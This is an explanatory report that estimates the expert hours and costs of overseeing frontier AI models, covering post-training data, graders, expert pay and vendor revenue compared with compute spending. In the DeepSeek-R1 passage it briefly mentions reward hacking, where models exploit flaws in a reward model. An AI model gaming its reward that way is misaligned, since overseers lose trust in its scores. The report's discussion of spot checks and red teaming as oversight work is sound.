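# How much expert time the oversight of frontier AI models would require

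## What expert oversight involves and how its hours are counted

Expert oversight of AI models is the work that doctors, lawyers, engineers, mathematicians and other specialists do to help train models and check their output. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, because they now do work that a layperson cannot judge. For example, a tax memo may read well but apply the wrong rule. Software does most of the scoring during training, but experts still have to decide what a good tax memo looks like and notice when the software scores a bad one highly. The natural unit for this work is the expert hour, which is one hour of paid work by a person qualified in the field of the task.

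### Where experts enter training and testing

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of general writing. At that stage it can continue a document but does not reliably do what a user wants. The training that follows, called post-training, shapes the model's skills and behavior. Much of it uses human data, which is training or test material that people are paid to write, grade or correct.

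In a demonstration, the simplest kind of human data, a person writes a good answer and the developer trains the model to imitate it. Preference comparison takes less work, because the person only reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on many such choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts these scores until 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), read as the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, fits the choices people made. The reward model can then score new answers without a person. The developer uses these scores to train the main model by reinforcement learning (RL), a trial-and-error process in which each update makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

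Developers now also train models on whole jobs that are scored automatically. Barber and Denain describe how this works in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, based on interviews with 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers. An RL environment is a simulated workplace, such as a code repository or a copy of a booking site, in which the model is trained. A task is an instruction plus a grader (some call it a verifier), which is a program, a test or another model that scores each attempt. One attempt by a model at one task is a rollout. The grader for a bug fix can run the code's tests. When no such test exists, as with a legal memo, a grading model compares the work with a rubric, a list of criteria that an expert has usually written. Evaluation uses the same ingredients to test a model without changing it.

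*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of ordinary professional work, includes most of the jobs that experts do in oversight. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations. Each task pairs a request with a professional's finished work, the standard for judging the models. (If the professional is also timed, the attempt is called a human baseline.) The experts estimated that a task takes a professional seven hours on average. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times, and five times on average, and the writers revised it between reviews. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, further experts compared unlabeled human and model work, spending over an hour on each comparison. The team then trained an automatic grader, which agreed with a human expert 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with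 each other 71% of the time.

HealthBench is an OpenAI test that uses rubrics to grade models' responses in medical conversations. National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians helped to define the criteria, write the rubrics and compare the grading model's judgments with human ones. The test contains 5,000 conversations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Physicians who responded without AI help did worse than the most advanced models, so their responses are a weak standard for judging models, although their criteria may still be sound.

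Auditing an automatic grader can be a small job or an ongoing one. For a test of GPT-5 on biological weapons questions, OpenAI compared a grading model's judgments with those of one trusted biosecurity expert and adjusted the rubric where the expert objected. Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI labs, describes a routine audit in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Mercor runs the customer's model ten times on a task and scores every attempt against the rubric. Software and human reviewers then check whether the scores are right.

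### From crowd workers to specialists

The people who first gave this kind of feedback were not experts and did not need to be. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They had a description of a sentence or two to go by and took three to five seconds per choice. Each experiment needed only between 30 minutes and five hours of human time because people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model provided feedback on the rest.

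Text comparisons took longer. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts, using only forums that the general population could understand. The work took "thousands of labeler hours" and a good deal of researchers' time. If "thousands" means 3,000 to 5,000, each comparison took roughly three to five minutes, counting all labeler hours.

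In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to 33,000. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, and ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Their general instruction was to skip requests that called for expertise they lacked. Meta's larger effort, described in *Llama 2* (2023), collected 27,540 written examples and 1,418,091 comparisons, with answers averaging 234 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Meta's researchers stopped commissioning written examples partly because the model's own answers were often as good as the annotators'.

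The limits of the approach were visible before InstructGPT. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes an attempt to have a model summarize entire novels. Having judges read each novel first would have made each data point over 50 times more expensive, so the researchers had the model summarize short passages and then had people judge summaries of those summaries. The general problem of supervising work that takes people a lot of time or expertise to evaluate is called scalable oversight.

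Foody says the shift from crowd workers to software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers happened around 2024. In his example, lawyers from large firms write up a scenario from a real project, outline the emails and files that would accompany it, and write the request and the rubric. Some of Mercor's tasks take a person a few hours and some up to a month. Foody sells this labor and so has reason to present the shift as complete, but GDPval, which comes from a lab, shows much the same thing. An hour-long comparison in GDPval takes about 900 times as long as one of the four-second choices of 2017.

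### The formula

Experts spend their hours either writing tasks or judging outputs, so the total has two terms:

H = (M·b + N·c·k·h) / q

H is the number of paid expert hours. The cost to the lab is H·w/s. k counts expert judgments, each of which is one decision about one output, such as a grade, a ranking or a correction. The values in the last column are invented and deliberately round.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
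|---|---|---|
| M | Tasks written | 1,000 |
| b | Expert hours to write one task, including its rubric, trial solution and reviews | 10 |
| N | Model outputs | 200,000 |
| c | Coverage: the share of outputs that an expert checks | 1% |
| k | Expert judgments per checked output | 2 |
| h | Checking time: expert hours per judgment | 1 |
| q | Usable share: the share of paid expert hours that yields sound, independent human work | 70% |
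| w | Hourly pay | $100 |
| s | Share of the bill that reaches the expert | 50% |

Writing takes 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 hours. Experts also check 1% of 200,000 outputs, or 2,000, and give each one two one-hour judgments, which adds 4,000 hours. Dividing the total of 14,000 hours by 0.7 gives 20,000 paid hours. Because only half the bill reaches the expert, the lab pays $200 per paid hour, or $4 million in all. Paid hours can also be calculated from a vendor's gross revenue, which is everything it bills, including what it passes on to its experts. They equal that revenue times s, the share that reaches experts, divided by w, the experts' hourly pay.

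Labs choose the coverage, c, and keep it tiny because N is large. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a training run of 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers to every question, or 5.3 million outputs in total. Spending one expert hour on each would have taken about 2,700 people working full time for a year. DeepSeek avoided this by training on mathematics, code and logic problems whose answers a fixed rule could check. It did not use reward models for these problems, because in long training runs models learn to exploit a reward model's flaws, a failure known as reward hacking. Where no fixed rule exists, expert spot checks are one defense against reward hacking, but they take many hours. In the invented example, raising c from 1% to 10% increases the total from 20,000 hours to about 71,000.

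Expert hours also depend on how many people judge each output. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had a single judge, "for cost reasons", even though its labelers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. GDPval's team took three samples from each model on each of 220 tasks and gave every sample to three graders. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which would take about 2,000 expert hours or more if each comparison took its own hour. Researchers disagree about whether extra judges are worth it. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that, on a fixed budget, rating many items once gives more stable results than rating half as many twice. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) favors more responses per item. The disagreement may be largely because the second paper's data include ratings of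 toxic text, where reasonable people differ and the spread of opinion is part of what the study measures. For specialist work, the value of extra judges probably depends on whether the field has settled standards.

Writing time and checking time can both rise with task length, the time a skilled person needs to do the task without AI. Checking time can be modelled as h = a·T^β, where T is task length, a is a constant and β is the checking exponent. Checking time grows in proportion to task length if β is 1 and does not grow if β is 0. Suppose the invented tasks become twice as long and take twice as long to write. The total doubles to 40,000 hours if β is 1 and rises to about 34,000 if β is 0. The gap is modest only because experts check so little here. At 10% coverage, the totals would be 143,000 and 86,000 hours respectively.

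A lab also can't keep task length fixed. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. As the horizon rises, old tasks become too easy, and a model learns nothing from a task it always passes. Barber and Denain's interviewees describe discarding tasks once the pass rate reaches around 70%. Foody expects the next tasks to take a person 100 hours, or even 1,000.

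The usable share, q, has the weakest evidence of any factor. Paid hours are wasted when an expert makes mistakes or pastes in a chatbot's answer, and the vendors best placed to measure this have little reason to publish a low figure. Dividing by q also assumes that somebody identifies the unusable hours and pays for replacements. If nobody does, the lab in the example pays for 14,000 hours and unknowingly gets only 9,800 usable ones.

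### Oversight and capability data

The formula counts all expert hours, regardless of their purpose. Some go to oversight in the narrow sense of finding a model's errors and misbehavior. Others produce data that a lab buys to make the model better at tasks such as contract law or spreadsheets. A rubric that penalizes false legal citations serves both purposes. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final tests. More than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, which made the product both safer and more useful. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this work cut unwanted responses by 65% to 80%.

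Published figures rarely separate work on helpfulness from work on safety, and the ones given here count comparisons, answer pairs or prompts rather than hours. *Llama 2* reports Meta's own comparisons as a single total. The same table splits an older set from Anthropic into 122,387 comparisons for helpfulness and 43,966 for harmlessness, so harmlessness makes up about a quarter of that set. DeepSeek-AI lists 66,000 pairs of answers for helpfulness and 106,000 labeled prompts for safety, but a model rather than a person judged the helpfulness pairs.

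OpenAI did publish hours for GPT-5. Over 400 outside testers and experts spent more than 5,000 hours, or about 12 hours each, on red teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave. For GPT-5.6, in 2026, OpenAI again used human experts and outside testers, and added over 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for ways around its safeguards. H does not include this machine time. Mercor logged 2.5 million expert hours in a single quarter, according to Foody, who says its customers care about model improvement. The comparison is loose because Mercor serves many companies, some of its tasks go into tests, and OpenAI's count covers one release and omits its own staff. But Mercor's figure is about 500 times OpenAI's, and these differences would have to be very large to explain the gap.

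## What an hour and a judgment from an expert cost

Labs often buy expert hours through data vendors such as Mercor, and pay more for each hour than the expert earns. Public figures mostly describe the expert's wage, and range from $16 to $1,000 an hour. Some of that range reflects differences between jobs. The rest arises because some figures are advertised rates, some are company averages, and some are what workers actually earned.

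### Advertised and average pay

Advertised rates are the easiest to find and the highest. In October 2026, recruiters offered up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to condensed matter physicists and up to $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for labeling by oncologists, which may be what the buyer pays rather than what the doctor earns. A figure of $1,000 an hour comes from the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

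These ceilings are a poor guide to the typical offer. The job board AITraining.jobs tracks the vendors' listings and publishes each platform's median advertised rate in *The AI Training Rate Card*. The table gives the highest and lowest of these medians in four fields for the four weeks to December 4, 2026.

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
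| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Advertised pay depends more on the platform than on the field. The highest median rates in medicine and software differ by a factor of only 1.6, but within a single field the best-paying platform advertises roughly 4 to 10 times as much as the worst. Part of this gap exists because some platforms hire mainly where wages are low. But among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform still advertised 4.35 times the rate of the worst in the typical kind of work.

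Average pay is lower than the famous rates. Sacra's *Mercor*, an analyst's profile of the company, puts average expert earnings above $85 an hour. Foody gave an average of $95 in November 2025, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Both figures probably come from Mercor, and if the company averaged over hours rather than people, a few busy, highly paid specialists could have raised them.

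Generalists earn less. Mercor's job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation material. Even this job requires master's-level study, or a bachelor's degree from a prestigious institution and two to three years' experience. The $16 rate was for tagging Instagram videos, which is human data work but hardly expert work.

### What experts actually receive

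Vendors pay the hourly rate only for the hours they count. Applicants for Mercor's generalist job have a short conversation with an AI interviewer and then take an assessment, and Mercor lists only the assessment as paid. Workers lose more later on. Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next*, a report in The Verge and New York Magazine. One of them, a former journalist who goes by Katya, had applied for dozens of jobs and got three. Mercor paused her first project two days after she started and canceled it a few days later.

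Some work also goes unrecorded. Mercor's contractors install software that tracks their time to the second, and the company can deduct time that the software classes as unproductive. Workers told Dzieza that they switched it off while reading instructions, or kept working unpaid after passing a task's target time. Suppose an expert on $90 an hour is paid for ten hours in a week and spends two more unpaid hours on applications, instructions and overruns. The expert then earns $900 for 12 hours of work, or $75 an hour.

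The lab doesn't pay for those two hours, but leaving them out of the records makes oversight look quicker than it is. If experts stop the clock to meet a target, a lab that plans from the recorded times will underestimate the effort the next batch needs.

Few contractors work close to full time at these rates. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $930 a week each, or 10 to 11 hours of work at $85 to $95 an hour. Earnings vary widely. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month, while EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) describes a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

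### From hourly pay to the price of a judgment

Experts receive 60% to 70% of what Mercor bills, according to Sacra, and the rest covers the company's costs and profit. For an expert who earns $90 an hour, the lab therefore pays between about $129 and $150 an hour, or about $138 if the expert's share is 65%.

That share is for one vendor, and others may keep more or less. Sacra also reports that Mercor typically charges a 30% fee when a client hires someone directly. If the client pays that fee on top of the wage, an hour at a $90 wage costs $117. Neither price includes the time the lab's own staff must spend specifying the work and checking the results.

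Multiplying this hourly price (w/s) by the checking time (h) and the number of judgments (k) gives the price of judging one output:

price per output = (w/s) × h × k

With one judge, the result is the price of a single judgment. The examples below use a share of 65%.

| Case | Pay per hour | Price per hour | Hours per judgment | Judgments | Price per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short preference comparison by a generalist | $55 | $85 | 1/15 (4 minutes) | 1 | $5.60 |
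| One-hour comparison by a professional | $90 | $138 | 1 | 1 | $138 |
| The same comparison with three graders | $90 | $138 | 1 | 3 | $415 |
| Day-long review by two average-paid experts | $90 | $138 | 8 | 2 | $2,200 |
| Day-long review by two civil rights attorneys | $400 | $615 | 8 | 2 | $9,800 |

A comparison of Reddit summaries in 2020 typically took four minutes, while one in GDPval took an hour. At Mercor's average rate, the 1,980 comparisons that GDPval needed for each model would cost about $274,000, though this is an estimate and not what OpenAI paid.

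The attorneys' review costs about 1,750 times as much as the short comparison. The longer checking time, a day instead of four minutes, accounts for a factor of 120, higher pay for a factor of about 7, and the second reviewer for a factor of 2. A lab could lower the cost by hiring lawyers at $141 an hour, the highest platform median for law, but it would still pay about $3,500 per review.

Published prices for actual judgments are rare. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives one for CHAI, a project in which people with experience in film, games or motion design correct AI-written descriptions of short video clips. Correcting the five captions for each clip takes about 15 minutes, or three minutes per caption. Annotators earn a base of $30 for 50 captions, or 60 cents each, which comes to $12 an hour if the 15 minutes includes only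 their own time. That is far below Mercor's generalist rate, even though the project chose its annotators from over 600 applicants through a series of exams.

### What moves the price

Scarcity probably explains part of the difference between a physicist's $170 and a software engineer's $120, but pay also depends on what else the expert could be doing. *I Work in Hollywood. Everyone Who Used to Make TV Is Now Secretly Training AI*, a first-person account, describes unemployed screenwriters hearing that Mercor paid $150 an hour. Plenty of writers were looking for work, so a high rate alone is weak evidence of a shortage.

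Exclusivity also raises the price, because a vendor can spread the cost of a set of tasks over several customers, but a lab that wants sole use of it has to cover the whole cost. Some knowledge is also hard to buy except from a vendor. Sacra argues that banks, consultancies and law firms are unlikely to give their working data to labs that could use it to automate their business. Mercor says it can supply their former employees instead.

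Confidentiality tends to hold wages down. Contractors aren't allowed to name the client and can describe their work only in general terms, so they can't use their experience to ask the next vendor for more pay. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that "this silence is like their pricing power". Confidentiality may also make hiring harder for vendors, who must test applicants from scratch because they can't see their past work.

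Rework raises the cost of each usable judgment, but the buyer does not always pay for it. In CHAI, a reviewer checks every caption and corrects the mistakes. An accurate annotator gets a $5 bonus on top of the $30, and the reviewer gets $15. As accuracy falls, the annotator's pay drops to as little as $15 and the reviewer's rises to as much as $35. The total is always $50 per set, or $1 per caption, so the correction is paid for out of the annotator's earnings. A lab without such a rule pays for the rework itself. If only 70% of paid hours are usable, as in the invented example earlier, a $138 judgment costs $198.

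Better models can raise the labor cost of each piece of work, as careless workers can. A linguist who wrote rubrics for questions that the client's model could not answer told Dzieza that his output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best during late 2025, because the model kept finding the right papers. If his paid hours and hourly rate stayed the same, the labor cost of each rubric at least tripled.

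Training is the cost that hourly rates reflect least. Cen and colleagues report that they spent more on training annotators than on anything else, including the annotation itself. A newcomer typically needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy, and only about 20 of the applicants went on to correct captions. At $50 per set, the captions for the project's roughly 4,000 videos cost about $20,000. Training must have cost more than that, so the full cost of a caption was over $2 rather than $1. Training was also the main reason the team stopped at 4,000 videos.

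How much training adds to the cost of each judgment depends on how long people stay. If a specialist who costs the lab $138 an hour needs 60 hours of paid training, the lab spends about $8,300 before the first usable judgment. That adds about $83 to each judgment if the specialist makes 100, but only about $8 if they make 1,000. Labs often pause a project to see how the new data affects the model, and sometimes they then change the specification or switch vendors. A senior employee at one vendor described to Dzieza what happens when a purchase falls through and a thousand trained people have no work. Some of those people will have moved on by the time the next order arrives, and the vendor must train their replacements.

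### Whether pay has risen since 2024

Average pay has probably risen, while many individual workers' pay has fallen. Both can happen because the mix of workers has shifted toward specialists. If half of a vendor's hours pay $40 and half pay $120, the average is $80. If specialists' share of the hours then grows to three-quarters while both rates drop by 10%, the average rises to $90. We therefore can't tell from Foody's $95 figure whether a given lawyer or linguist earns more than before.

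Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed reported that pay fell and demands rose as projects went on. Katya's third project was much like her first but harder, with no extra time and pay that was $8 an hour lower. A retail expert's target time per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, which cuts pay per task by 56% even at a constant hourly rate. The largest documented cut came in November 2025, when Mercor ended the Instagram project, which paid about 5,000 people $21 an hour, and invited them to do the same job for $16, less than California's minimum wage. Business Insider found that rates were also falling at other major companies in the field.

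Dzieza's sources say pay can fall even when the expertise is worth as much as before. A vendor quotes the lab a price, the lab revises its instructions, and the tasks take longer than the quote allowed. The vendor then lowers pay or pushes people to work faster. A Mercor spokesperson replied that the work is project-based and can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. This reply addresses the complaints about instability better than those about pay.

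Scarce specialists have done better than generalists. A Mercor contractor told Advisor Perspectives in early 2026 that they would never again earn as much as they were earning then, and the $400 listings for attorneys came months later. Top rates have probably risen since 2024, but showing this would take figures for the same job then and now, which the vendors don't publish. The evidence that generalists' pay has fallen is stronger, although it comes mostly from workers at one company, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a reporter.

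The courts could raise prices. Dzieza counted three class-action suits against Mercor within six months, all alleging that the company wrongly treats its workers as independent contractors. If the plaintiffs win, vendors may have to pay for overtime, breaks and some of workers' currently unpaid hours, and they would probably try to pass the cost on to the labs.

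## Spending on human data compared with spending on compute

If human data is a small part of a lab's budget, the lab can absorb a rise in experts' pay. Researchers disagree about whether it is small. One estimate puts spending on human data at three times the cost of training the leading models. According to another, labs spend far more on compute, the chip time used to train and run models, than on RL environments. The two sides disagree mostly because they count different compute.

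### What the vendors take in

Mercor's revenue is the best documented. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for 2025. About 91% of the first-half revenue, or $560 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products. According to Zhidongxi's *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same documents, Mercor kept about a third of its revenue, roughly $200 million, after paying contractors.

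Vendors more often publicize a run rate, also called annualized revenue, which is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12. A growing company's run rate is higher than what it billed over the past year. Mercor announced a run rate of $500 million in September 2025 and billed about $360 million that year. In June 2026 its run rate was $2 billion, according to Zhidongxi. That is about $167 million for the month, compared with a monthly average of $102 million for that half-year. Mercor reportedly pays its contractors $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. This fits the June run rate, since $1.5 billion would be about two-thirds of $2.2 billion in annual revenue.

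| Vendor | Revenue | Period | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 | Gross revenue |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion | 2026 | Gross run rate, AI training only |
| Surge AI | Over $1 billion | 2024 | Reported revenue |
| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 | Reported revenue, all businesses |
| micro1 | $100 million | July 2025 | Run rate |

The Handshake figure of $550 million for January comes from The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025), the source for the last three rows, reports a Handshake run rate of $150 million in November 2025. Either the business more than tripled in two months or the November figure left out the experts' share.

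Scale's revenue is also hard to interpret, because the company sells AI applications and government services as well as data. It reportedly expected $2 billion in revenue in 2025, but it told The Verge that its data and applications businesses were each generating nine figures, which would put their total below $2 billion. The Verge describes a surge in demand at Turing, another large vendor, but doesn't give its revenue.

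Adding up vendors' revenues can count the same work twice when one vendor subcontracts to another. In early 2024, Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers to produce training data. If a lab paid Scale $150 for an hour of that work and Scale paid Mercor $110, the two vendors would together report $260 of revenue, although the lab spent only $150. Handshake's founder also recalls established data vendors coming to him for experts, so such subcontracting was probably common.

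### Estimates for the whole industry

*Feeding the machine* puts labs' spending on data at over $10 billion in 2025, the vast majority of it by about five companies. The estimate comes from investors and industry insiders, and according to the article, no good statistics exist. The Online Journalism Awards' *The invisible labor of AI*, a later award entry for The Verge's reporting, repeats the figure in a way that can be read as meaning that Mercor alone costs its customers $10 billion a year, almost 28 times what it billed in 2025.

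Will Depue's essay *A Stargate for Data*, which argues for a vast expansion of data collection, gives a lower figure of roughly $7 billion a year for spending across all vendors, excluding the labs' internal work. He doesn't show how he arrived at it, but it looks plausible for mid-2026. The most recent figures for Mercor, Handshake, Surge and Scale add up to between $5 billion and $6 billion, depending on whether Scale reached its target, and there are dozens of smaller vendors. Surge has probably also grown since 2024, although the total includes some double counting.

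The $10 billion figure is harder to support. Mercor's billings, Scale's target and Surge's 2024 revenue total about $3.4 billion, so most of the rest would have to come from growth at Surge, smaller vendors, licensed datasets or the labs' own teams. Split among five companies, $10 billion would also average about $2 billion each. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, all but $2.9 billion of it on compute, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending. If Anthropic had paid an average share of the $10 billion, it would have had about $1 billion left for staff and other non-compute expenses.

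OpenAI, Google and Meta could have spent more on human data. OpenAI's 2025 costs were a reported $34 billion, close to half of it paid to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Still, $7 billion is the better working estimate of what vendors receive, and $10 billion is a reasonable upper estimate once internal work is included.

### Which compute to count

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang added up 2024 revenue estimates for major data vendors, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. They also added up the reported compute costs of training top models released that year, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. The vendors' total revenue was about 3.1 times the total compute cost. Since Scale and Surge alone took in nearly $1.9 billion, the compute total was probably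 around $600 million.

That compute total covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. Zhu and Kang state in their notes that it leaves out failed runs, small-scale experiments and models that were never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed their compute costs when they listed on the stock market.

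For most models, the researchers estimated the cost of a final run from the number of arithmetic operations it needed:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is measured in operations per second, and utilization is the share of that speed the chips reach. A run of 10^25 operations on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 and 25% utilization takes about 11 million chip-hours, which cost about $22 million at $2 each.

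The OpenAI share is uncertain because it depends heavily on the estimated cost of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 assumes that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges imply a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion for GPT-4.5, compared with a central estimate of about $500 million for all of OpenAI's final runs. The R&D total of $5 billion is also uncertain because it includes $2 billion for research compute, which Epoch AI inferred from a reported $1 billion by assuming that OpenAI spread the cost over two years.

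Multiplying 3.1 by the share of R&D compute that goes to final runs converts Zhu and Kang's ratio to the broader definition:

| Compute counted | Human data spending as a multiple of compute, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | 3.1 |
| All R&D compute, at MiniMax's share | 0.70 |
| All R&D compute, at Z.ai's share | 0.38 |
| All R&D compute, at OpenAI's share | 0.30 |
| R&D compute plus serving customers, at OpenAI's share | 0.22 |

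The lower R&D figures are more credible. If the vendors together took in about $2 billion in 2024, their revenue equaled 40% of what OpenAI alone spent on R&D compute, and other labs also had large compute bills.

The broader definition is also fairer. Vendors' revenue includes data that labs bought for experiments and for models they never released, so the matching compute figure should include those experiments and models too. The revenue also includes sales to companies that train no language models, such as makers of self-driving cars. Zhu and Kang's definition suits the narrower question of what a follower would pay to repeat a recipe that somebody else has already worked out, since the follower can skip most of the experiments.

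But a follower may also be able to avoid much of the cost of data by training on the outputs of another company's model, a practice called distillation. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose.

Zhu and Kang also report that labeling costs grew by a factor of 88 from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew by a factor of 1.3. The factor of 88 can't describe the industry's total, because if vendors took in about $2 billion in 2024, they would have taken in only $23 million in 2023, when Scale was already an established company. Zhu and Kang attribute the factor largely to Mercor, which went from $1 million to $100 million in annualized revenue, so it may be an average of individual companies' growth rates.

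### Two cases at $100 per data point

To support their ratio, Zhu and Kang estimate the data costs of two models with published training costs. MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 samples in its reinforcement learning and $500,000 of compute. At an assumed $100 per sample, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used about 600 samples and $360 of compute. At the same price, its data would have cost $60,000, or 167 times the compute. They point out that data would still cost more than compute at $10 per sample.

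The arithmetic is correct. Compute would cost more than human data only if each sample cost less than $3.57 for MiniMax-M1 or $0.60 for SkyRL-SQL. A price of $100 per sample is not high for custom work, since Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quote $200 to $2,000 for a single RL task.

The cases don't show that anybody paid these sums. MiniMax gave no labeling costs, and Zhu and Kang say their price applies only if a person labeled the sample, not if another model generated it. Problems taken from public collections would also cost far less than $100 each.

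The compute figures also cover very little. Nobody can build a language model from scratch for $360, so SkyRL-SQL must have been a cheap adjustment to an existing one. MiniMax's $500,000 paid for one stage of one model. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute in the first three quarters of 2025, so even if the $14 million data bill were real, it would have been about a tenth of that.

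Frontier labs also appear to use far more compute per task than either case suggests. Mechanize, which sells training environments, estimates that labs spend about $2,400 on compute per task during reinforcement learning, which is more than most tasks cost to buy.

### Compute spending in 2026

Barber and Denain make the opposite case. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the year after September 2025, while OpenAI was projected to spend around $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026, roughly double the 2025 amount. The first figure is about 5% of the second, but they come from different companies, and environments are only part of what labs buy from experts.

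Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives $9.863 billion for the quarter and $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The $1 billion Anthropic planned to spend on environments is about 5% of that nine-month total. If Anthropic kept roughly to its plan, Barber and Denain's conclusion holds within a single company.

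This bill includes the cost of serving customers, which has little to do with training. In 2025, about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending went to R&D. If that share still held, R&D accounted for about $6 billion of the third-quarter total, over three times what the vendor industry takes in per quarter on Depue's figure. The quarter may also have been unusually expensive, because Anthropic bought $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute. Multiplying the quarter's total by four to get $40 billion a year assumes, like any run rate, that spending stays at the same level.

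Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed for its planned stock market listing, is the obvious place to look for the cost of human data. Neither Sacra's profile nor EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that cost. The ten main takeaways in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, include compute commitments of roughly $800 billion but no data costs.

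Anthropic's reported totals put an upper limit on what it spent on human data. In the first nine months of 2026 it had $33.2 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $1.3 billion, so its operating costs were about $34.5 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up about $18.8 billion of that, leaving $15.7 billion for staff, stock awards, marketing, donations and human data together. Human data therefore cost Anthropic less than compute, and almost certainly far less.

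The Chinese companies' accounts give tighter limits on human data spending because they list staff costs separately. Spending on everything other than compute and staff equals 61% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 26% at Z.ai. This includes marketing and other expenses, but excludes any annotators on the payroll, who would count as staff.

The two largest known compute bills give a rough ratio of human data spending to compute spending for 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute this year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Anthropic will have spent about $29 billion if its fourth quarter matches its third. Vendor revenue of $7 billion would be 9% of the combined $79 billion, and $10 billion would be 13%. Counting only the two companies' R&D compute, about $36 billion, raises the shares to 19% and 28%. All four percentages overstate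 the industry-wide ratio, because vendor revenue includes purchases by Google, Meta and others whose compute spending is not counted.

Spending on human data and spending on compute overlap. In Mercor's November 2026 funding announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody writes that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, so part of a lab's payment for human data ends up buying compute.

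### The forecast of $100 billion a year

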